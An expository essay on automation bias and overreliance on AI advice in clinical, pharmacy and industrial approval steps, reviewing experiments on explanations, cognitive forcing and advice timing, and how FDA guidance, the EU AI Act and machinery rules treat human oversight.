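In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) treat checking as a choice in which users weigh effort against benefits. A user can accept the advice, do the task alone, or verify the advice, perhaps with the help of the explanation. If verifying with the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, it gives the user no new reason to check.

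A simplified version of this account predicts that a user will check if

*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check will reveal the error, *B* is the benefit to the user of catching it, and *C* is the cost of checking in time and effort.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking online workers to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the proposed route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

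Checking a highlighted route is much quicker than solving a large maze, but it saves little effort on a small one. A written route takes more work to check because the reader has to trace each direction on the maze. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, summarises the five studies, which had 731 participants, and reports that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* adds that people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

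This account suggests why even conscientious users may stop checking a reliable device. If 1.5% of vials were misfilled, a pharmacist would encounter about one false approval in 4,300 vials. At five extra seconds per vial, the pharmacist would spend about six hours checking for each false approval caught, even if the check always worked. Six hours may be reasonable to keep a wrong drug from a patient, but the pharmacist has to make the extra check on every vial and almost never finds a false approval.

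### Whether the user can verify the answer

An easy check is of little use if it does not show whether the advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that spelling out the AI's reasoning is not enough. It adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation method.

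Mazes are an exception, because an unbroken route to an exit proves that the exit is right. The Siemens heatmaps came close to such proof, since workers could compare the marked spot with a picture of a faultless board. A list of blood pressure readings, however, cannot prove that a dose of noradrenaline is right.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (2024), Zhang, Buchner and colleagues tested feature-based explanations with 200 people on decisions of varying difficulty. Explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder. For the hardest decisions, explanations may have increased it.

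This seems to contradict the cost account, which predicts that explanations help most with hard tasks. But a highlighted route is just as conclusive in a large maze as in a small one. A feature attribution leaves the user to judge whether the listed features justify the answer, which is easier for someone who already knows the answer. Feature attributions may therefore be least useful in the difficult cases where a clinician most needs help.

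An explanation also has to give users information they do not already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two experiments to measure how much information explanations added to people's own judgement. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions when the task was to detect deceptive text. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, explanations added little to what people had worked out themselves, and their decisions barely improved.

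The paper recommends first testing how people perform without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. In a pharmacy, such a test might show that the errors people miss mostly involve look-alike tablets. An enlarged picture of the tablet's imprint beside the expected imprint would help with those errors more than a green tick, and a pharmacist could check it in a second or two.

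### Advice first, judgement first or disagreement only

Designers can also choose when the advice appears in the approval step. If it appears with the case, users may anchor on it and look for evidence that supports it. If users have to record their own judgement first, they can compare it with the advice, but may defend their first answer out of confidence or pride. A system can show its advice only when it differs from the user's judgement. This saves time when the two agree, but lets through any error that both have made.

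In their 2026 pharmacy study, Kim and colleagues describe two experiments with medical professionals that reached opposite conclusions about whether to show the AI's advice before or after people make their own diagnosis. In 2022, Fogliato and colleagues asked veterinary radiologists to diagnose animals from X-rays. The radiologists diagnosed better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who diagnosed first rarely changed their minds and rated the AI as less useful. Yin and colleagues gave physicians clinical cases and found that those who diagnosed first engaged more deeply with the advice and were more accurate.

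Both results could be right. Recording a first answer probably gives a person's own judgement more weight. This helps if that judgement is good or if disagreement makes the person look again, but it does harm if the AI is more accurate and the person will not revise. The veterinary radiologists may even have resisted more wrong advice when they diagnosed first, because someone who rarely changes an answer ignores good and bad advice alike. Overall diagnostic performance cannot show whether they did.

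Kim and colleagues compared showing AI advice from the start with showing it only when the AI disagreed with the user. Each of 50 pharmacists checked 100 vials without AI, 100 with the AI's checkboxes visible from the start, and 100 with a message that appeared only if the AI disagreed with their decision. The message stated that the AI disagreed and asked them to confirm or change their response. After each vial checked with AI, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100.

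Trust changed by an average of 15.4 points after a disagreement message and by 5.9 points when the advice was visible from the start. Kim and colleagues report that a false alarm about a correctly filled vial reduced trust by 17.8 points when the AI's message appeared only on disagreement, and by 16.0 points when the advice was visible from the start. They warn that contradicting an expert who was right may make that person too sceptical of the AI.

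The published counts cast doubt on the finding about false alarms. With 16 false alarms per 100 vials, 50 pharmacists should have produced about 800 ratings in each condition, but the paper lists only 76 and 90. It lists about 800 for false approvals, which should have been much rarer. If the two labels were swapped, the steeper loss of trust followed false approvals. False alarms would then have reduced trust less when advice appeared only after a disagreement (9.6 points) than when it appeared from the start (12.8 points).

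In the same counts, the AI was wrong in 837 of the 1,031 cases (81%) where its message disagreed with the pharmacist's first decision. This figure does not depend on the labels. Most disagreements were the AI's mistakes because the researchers had lowered its accuracy to 79% and the pharmacists were usually right.

The mix would be very different in a working pharmacy. If 1.5% of vials were misfilled, the model had its normal accuracy of 98.5%, and pharmacists made first decisions as well as they did in the trial, they would get about 60 messages per 1,215 vials. About 70% of the messages would be right, but fewer than two would stop a misfill, because most of the correct ones would be about good vials that the pharmacist had rejected.

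Kim and colleagues analysed trust and not the pharmacists' final decisions, so the study cannot show which order catches more errors. The practical choice also depends on how the work begins:

- **Advice from the start** is hard to avoid when the advice itself creates the decision. An anaesthetist may not be considering fluid until the prompt appears, and an endoscopist may not have noticed the polyp that the software marks.
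- **Judgement first** suits intensive care doses, insulin doses and ultrasound diagnoses. The clinician usually has minutes and has to form an opinion anyway, so the extra cost is mainly the few seconds needed to record it.
- **Disagreement only** suits vials and circuit boards, where people make hundreds of quick decisions and agree with the AI on most of them. The user needs time to look again only when a message appears.

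### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think instead of accepting a conclusion automatically. Doctors and pilots used such steps long before AI, for example in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", when a doctor pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Designers of AI systems can delay the advice, show it only on request, or require users to give their own answer first.

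*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people rarely analyse each recommendation and its explanation, and instead develop a general rule about when to follow the AI, such as accepting anything that looks reasonable. A better explanation will do little for someone following such a rule, but an interruption might make them look at the case.

*AI Watchdog* reports that in experiments with one-off decisions, forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that users often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also add to mental workload and make people perform worse.

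Annoying users affects safety as well as comfort. They may type a careless first answer just to reach the advice, and a hospital may switch the feature off. Researchers also need to report needless overrides, because an interruption may simply make people doubt all advice.

Forcing functions do not always work, even against overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. The people most likely to accept advice without thinking may therefore be the ones forcing functions help least.

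A gentler approach is to leave part of the explanation for the user to work out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 others who corrected short texts. Each person received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But *AI Watchdog* reports, in its summary of research on partial solutions, that showing the complete solution worked better still. This fits the verifiability account, since a person can check a complete path directly but has to finish a partial one before checking it.

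### Time pressure

Explanations also take time to read, which a user with a deadline may not have, and they do not always improve decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, persuasive explanations made response times longer and more variable, while average accuracy stayed the same.

People with plenty of time may ignore the AI. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked people to judge factual claims using an AI verdict and two source documents. In early trials without a time limit, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers then set a limit of five minutes per claim and asked participants whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Because they made both changes together, the trials do not show the effect of the time limit alone.

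If people weigh the effort of checking advice against its benefit, a tight deadline should reduce checking, because they have less time to spare, and make the design of the explanation more important. The Siemens heatmaps did not slow workers down, so they could help even at ten seconds per board, while a paragraph of text might take all ten seconds to read. A direct test would give people the same advice and explanation under short and long deadlines and measure both error rates under each.

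The total time lost to a delay depends on how often the user has to decide. The table shows what a compulsory ten-second pause would add to some of the approval steps in earlier experiments.

| Approval step | Number of decisions | Time added by a ten-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid bolus during surgery | About 11 per operation in the French trial | Just under 2 minutes per operation |
| Intensive care dose | One per hour | 10 seconds per hour |
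| Circuit board | 200 in 35 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Filled vial | 1,215 per week | 3.4 hours per week |
| False alerts in colonoscopy | Up to 27 per examination | 4.5 minutes on a withdrawal of about 10 minutes |

An intensive care doctor adjusting a dose for the next hour could easily accept a ten-second pause, unless the patient's blood pressure was collapsing. In surgery, the pauses would add little time in total, but one might come during heavy bleeding. A factory or pharmacy would have time for the pause only in selected cases, such as products that people often confuse. In a control room, a fixed delay would be a poor choice because the pause might be harmless during a planned start-up but dangerous in an alarm flood.

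### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Some researchers propose that the system should not recommend an answer. In their approach, called evaluative AI, it shows the evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to choose, so there is no single answer to anchor on. For a patient with low blood pressure, the screen might list the signs for and against giving fluid, and the signs for and against giving a vasopressor.

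The experiment by Warren and colleagues partly supports this idea. They asked 208 online workers to judge eight claims each. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty.

Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Those who saw written explanations used the documents less, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. Participants tended to use the explanations if they trusted the AI more and the documents if they trusted it less. A fluent explanation may therefore make the most trusting users less likely to check the documents, which could show them when the AI is wrong.

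The errors people catch are stronger evidence than what they say is useful, and the participants still saw a recommendation. People may also leave evidence unopened if it is hard to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which answers with links to sources were associated with less overreliance, although people opened a link only 22–28% of the time. Putting the evidence on the same screen, as Warren and colleagues did, makes checking easier.

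In medicine, the closest example is the sepsis display that showed a patient's unusual features, which led most of the doctors who saw it to check further. But a system that only presents evidence can still mislead, because it may leave out the reading that matters or list many weak points on one side. Users also have to weigh the evidence themselves, which takes time and is difficult for beginners.

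Showing evidence for several options is practical when the user has minutes or longer, as in an insulin review, a biopsy decision or a maintenance plan. An endoscopist with a polyp on the screen can use a list of arguments only if it is very short. Pharmacists and board inspectors already have the best evidence in front of them, a photograph and a reference image, so enlarging the relevant part would be more useful than adding arguments.

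Removing the recommendation also changes how researchers have to measure safety. The error-catching rate and the needless override rate no longer apply, because there is no recommendation to accept or reject. An experiment would have to count the wrong final decisions people make with each design, and count harmful actions separately from harmful failures to act.

Another option is to give the AI only the parts of the work that it clearly does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found just three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than either alone (0.22), but the difference was not significant. For example, ultrasound software could measure a nodule and leave the biopsy decision to the doctor, who could check the endpoints of the measuring lines in a few seconds.

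## What regulators ask of explanations

Under US law, a program that recommends treatments from a patient's notes and laboratory results can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations. Its developer therefore has a strong incentive to explain them, but usually does not have to prove that the explanations help clinicians catch errors. Software that analyzes an ultrasound image is a medical device even if it only measures a nodule and leaves the biopsy decision to the doctor.

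### Four criteria for escaping regulation as a device

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation of it. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. **No images or signals.** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
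2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints information such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. **Support for a professional.** It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. **Independent review.** Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

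The FDA treats a list of treatment options as support for a professional, but a single specific diagnosis or treatment usually fails the third criterion. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to an article in the National Law Review, the agency does not say how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

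### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that developers give clinicians four kinds of information:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies;
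- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

Most of this is a general explanation that stays the same for every patient. It can still help. For example, a doctor who knows that the developer tested the software on few people over 80 has a reason to doubt its advice about an 85-year-old. But the doctor must have read the description beforehand and remember it when approving the recommendation.

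The information about the individual patient is closer to what a user needs before acting on a recommendation. A warning about a corrupted input could alert the user to an error that a feature attribution would miss, such as the invalid measurements in the French fluid trial.

The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. One program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's records and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA considers it a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the key variables behind each recommendation. Another program, for patients with chronic lung disease, bases its suggestions on age and daily steps. It compares the patient with similar people and reports how many days of step data are missing. The FDA considers this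 program exempt.

Under the four recommendations, a developer could use a feature attribution to supply the key variables without giving evidence that the attribution is faithful.

This legal criterion also concerns what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do, not what they actually do. Software could meet it by providing the required information, even if most clinicians never opened the explanation or used it to reject wrong advice. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check whether they meet the criterion, but does not specify which cases or what result they would need.

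### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA recognises that automation bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission. It considers the bias stronger in urgent situations, when users have too little time to weigh other information.

For this reason, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent-review criterion, however good its explanation is. The FDA also considers how much of the task the software automates.

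The 2022 guidance put the time limit under the criterion on support for a professional. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA moved it to the criterion on independent review but left its overall approach unchanged. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, notes that the FDA also moved the discussion of automation bias. The FDA published the new version on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions.

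The new position is more logical, because urgency affects whether a clinician can check advice, not whether the software is giving it. But Covington points out that the FDA still does not define "time critical", though the FDA's examples give some indication. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke can avoid the device rules, unless it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

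The time available is also only a rough guide to whether people can check a recommendation. The Siemens workers needed seconds, but a doctor may be unable to verify a dose even with an hour.

### An image classifier and a dosing aid

The criteria lead to very different results for two hypothetical products. One is a program on an ultrasound machine that labels a thyroid nodule benign or malignant. The other recommends insulin doses to hospital clinicians based on the diagnosis, laboratory results and drug list in the patient's record.

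| Criterion | On-device image classifier | Text-based dosing aid |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Fails | Passes if it uses separate test results, but not a continuous glucose monitor |
| Medical information | Fails, because its input is an image | Passes |
| Support for a professional | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnosis | Passes if it offers several options; a single dose may fail |
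| Independent review | Makes no difference | Passes if the decision is not urgent and the screen shows the basis for it |

The image classifier is a device because it analyses an image. Adding a heatmap, a written rationale or a perfectly faithful account of its computation would not change that, since software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The classifier would still be a device if it replaced the diagnosis with a ranked list of possibilities. The FDA's examples of devices include software that derives such a list from an image.

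Whether the dosing aid counts as a device depends on its design. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information and repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern, but acknowledges a continuum between them. Software that uses daily blood results to suggest several options for intravenous fluid is exempt, while software that monitors hourly oxygen and heart rate readings for deterioration is a device. The Shanghai system uses finger-prick glucose readings taken several times a day, which fall somewhere between these examples.

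The aid could also count as a device if it recommends exactly 6 units of insulin. Because 5 or 7 units might also be reasonable, the exception for a single appropriate option might not apply. A developer could avoid this problem by showing a range of doses and the reasons for choosing a higher or lower one. The aid would still need to support an unhurried review of the patient's treatment rather than an urgent correction.

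An exempt aid can reach clinicians without the FDA having reviewed its accuracy. The clinicians' own checking then matters much more as a safeguard, although doctors in the Shanghai trials rarely rejected such advice.

### Human factors testing

Developers of regulated devices may also have to test how people use them. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), updated in August, recommends ways to make devices safe and effective for their intended users and settings. In slides about an earlier version, the FDA said that manufacturers should submit human factors data if a device involves critical tasks, which are tasks that could cause serious harm if users did them incorrectly or not at all.

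A separate guidance document determines what the manufacturer submits. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, the maker of a new device with no critical tasks can explain why there are none, while submissions in the most demanding category need a report with validation testing. RAPS's *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* adds that the maker of a modified device may not need a new test if it provides objective evidence that existing safeguards still work.

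Validation testing takes place near the end of development. SoundRocket, a user research consultancy, says the testing must involve representative US users doing critical tasks under realistic conditions.

How the manufacturer defines those tasks largely determines whether the test includes wrong advice. If the task for a fluid prompt is "read the prompt and start the bolus", every prompt in the test can be correct, and an anaesthetist who approved everything would pass. If the task is "decide whether to give the bolus", the test needs some wrong prompts to show whether the anaesthetist is deciding or just agreeing. The FDA's order on fluid software lists overreliance as a health risk, which is a good reason to define the task as a decision.

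The FDA's draft advice on AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), has separate appendices on transparency, performance validation and usability evaluation. Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-Enabled Software Functions*, describe the draft's advice on managing risks and designing the interface for the "human-AI team". The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the draft also covers when study design should account for the joint performance of people and devices.

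Testing people and the device together would be better than testing the model alone, but overall accuracy can still hide how often people fail to notice wrong advice, as it did when lay people judged melanoma with written explanations. A study would have to report decisions on correct and wrong advice separately.

### Transparency and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, expected accuracy and known risks.

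Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a system's instructions to describe its ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". It does not require an explanation for every recommendation, so a hospital could receive accurate instructions for a device that gives no reasons for individual recommendations. The article also sets no test of whether users act correctly on the information they receive.

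Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
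- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

The article also requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively". A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight is not effective if users approve most wrong recommendations. However, Article 14 does not specify what share of errors users must catch, or require providers to measure it. A provider might try to meet the duty on automation bias with a warning and some training, but physicians trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. The article covers the danger of relying on AI too much, but not the danger of overriding it needlessly.

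Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognised from a distance, before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions for some police and border uses. The article has no such rule for drug doses or biopsies. Even when two people check, they can make the same mistake, particularly if both see the AI's answer first.

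None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the dates before and after the change:

| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
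| Stand-alone systems, including some in critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A device model already on the market by the relevant date can remain on sale without meeting the new duties unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

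The duties could also become narrower before they apply. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal or better protection, and can then limit requirements of the AI Act, including Articles 13 and 14. The European Union has also weakened the separate duty on AI literacy, so organisations must support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

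### Machines and operational technology

The Machinery Regulation will be the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply directly to machinery, but the Commission must add requirements that reflect those in the Act, including transparency and human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

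*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as moving the protection rather than dropping it. EUROGIP is more cautious, saying the protection's effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes. It is too early to know whether manufacturers will have to test how well operators catch errors. For more than 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the added AI requirements, although its general health and safety rules will cover machines that contain AI.

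Many systems that wait for a person's approval may fall outside the new requirements. The European Union now says that AI has no safety function if it is intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. A system that checks chocolate bars for cosmetic flaws would be a clear example. Software that recommends valve settings is harder to classify because it assists the user, but the law also counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people.

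*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more detailed advice for control rooms. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is in the loop, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

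The most useful recommendation for the approval step is to train operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. These checks could expose an error that the AI's explanation would repeat, like the false reading from the broken flow meter in the methanol tank example.

CISA and its partners also advise operators to request explanations, but say it is unclear whether current explanation techniques are adequate for operational technology. They advise organisations to compare the numbers of false alarms and real faults. All of this advice is voluntary, and the testing it describes focuses more on the AI system than on the operator's ability to reject bad recommendations.

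### Arguments for stricter and looser rules

Critics of the AI Act doubt that awareness of automation bias is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and context of use cause the bias. They also consider the awareness requirement difficult to enforce. A hospital can show that a doctor completed a course on automation bias, but this is weak evidence of how the doctor will respond to a prompt after dozens of others on a night shift.

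*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective, because effectiveness depends partly on people's understanding and awareness. The problem also arises outside Europe, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one interviewee says too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

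Supporters of looser rules emphasise the cost of regulation and the benefit of getting useful products to patients sooner. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the FDA's January changes as part of an effort to encourage wider use of digital health products and speed up their release. Delay can harm patients if the software gives better advice than they would otherwise receive, but wider use exposes more patients to errors that clinicians miss.

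The trade association MedTech Europe objects to two sets of rules for one device. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that makers of AI cancer-detection software already have to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor safety under EU device law, and that a separate AI procedure would repeat this work "without adding a single meaningful patient safety check". The association wanted the AI requirements to apply through device law, as they now will for machinery. It reports that the European Parliament supported this but that EU governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

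That dispute continues in the revision of the device laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make those laws the main framework for AI medical devices. Removing duplicate paperwork need not make patients less safe, since one procedure that measured how often users caught wrong advice would protect them better than two that only checked the instructions. But if lawmakers removed Article 14 without adding an equivalent to device law, they would also remove the explicit duty to address automation bias.

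A rule that required proof would have its own costs. If the true error-catching rate is *p*, the number of decisions on wrong advice needed to estimate it to within a margin *e*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *e*².

Estimating a rate of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 decisions, and would take more in practice because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. This is feasible for quick tasks. Each pharmacist in the Michigan trial saw 18 wrong recommendations in about an hour, so 15 pharmacists would make 270 such decisions. In intensive care, a simulation with 38 doctors produced only 76 decisions on unsafe advice.

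Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation, which is often impossible for a vasopressor dose. They could limit the test to doses that almost every doctor would consider dangerous, but a device could then pass even if its users regularly missed smaller errors.
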